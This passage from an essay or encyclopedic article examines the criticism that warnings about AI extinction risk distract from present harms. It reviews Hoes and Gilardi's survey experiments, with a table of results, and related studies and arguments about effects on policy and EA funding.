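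This is the best evidence that the movement's ideas had a large effect on the world, and the effect may have been the opposite of what many of its members wanted. It does not show that longtermism serves the companies' interests in general. Yudkowsky uses much the same ideas to argue for shutting down AI research, and a company that wanted a philosophical pretext for its work could find many arguments less likely to lead people to call for its closure.

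### Distraction from present harms

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" were not constructive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

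*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

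If the distraction claim were true of ordinary readers, people who saw the doomsday headlines should have become less worried about immediate harms than the control group. The table shows how their ratings of those harms differed from the control group's.

| Experiment | What participants rated | Difference from control group | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
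| Second | Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Second | Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| Third | AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| Third | Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.11 | No |
| Third | Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.07 | No |

The last column adjusts for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some would look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The same headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in the first and third experiments, but they did not reduce concern about other harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

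This is strong evidence about how members of the public react to a few headlines, but weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and weaker still about legislators. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly at once, but a legislative committee has limited hearings and staff, so time spent on extinction leaves less for biased hiring software. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich summary, saying that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments leave open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

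*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at public debate and policy as well, and finds the distraction claim largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms did not fall as talk of extinction increased, and in some cases it grew. This evidence is closer to the critics' question, but it cannot show how much more attention those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

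Campaigners also have reasons to doubt that talk of extinction dominates public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, any distraction probably happens among officials, donors and advisers, and none of these message tests included them.

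Crary alleges that it does happen there. She says that people who fear a rogue AI often try to block regulation aimed at other harms, and that "AI safety" as they use the term leaves out privacy, bias, the treatment of workers and energy use. The pause letter is a counterexample, since it also called for measures against present harms. Spending on AI has not ended EA's support for the poor, either. Coefficient Giving's commitments to global health in 2026 are about as large as those it expects to make to AI.
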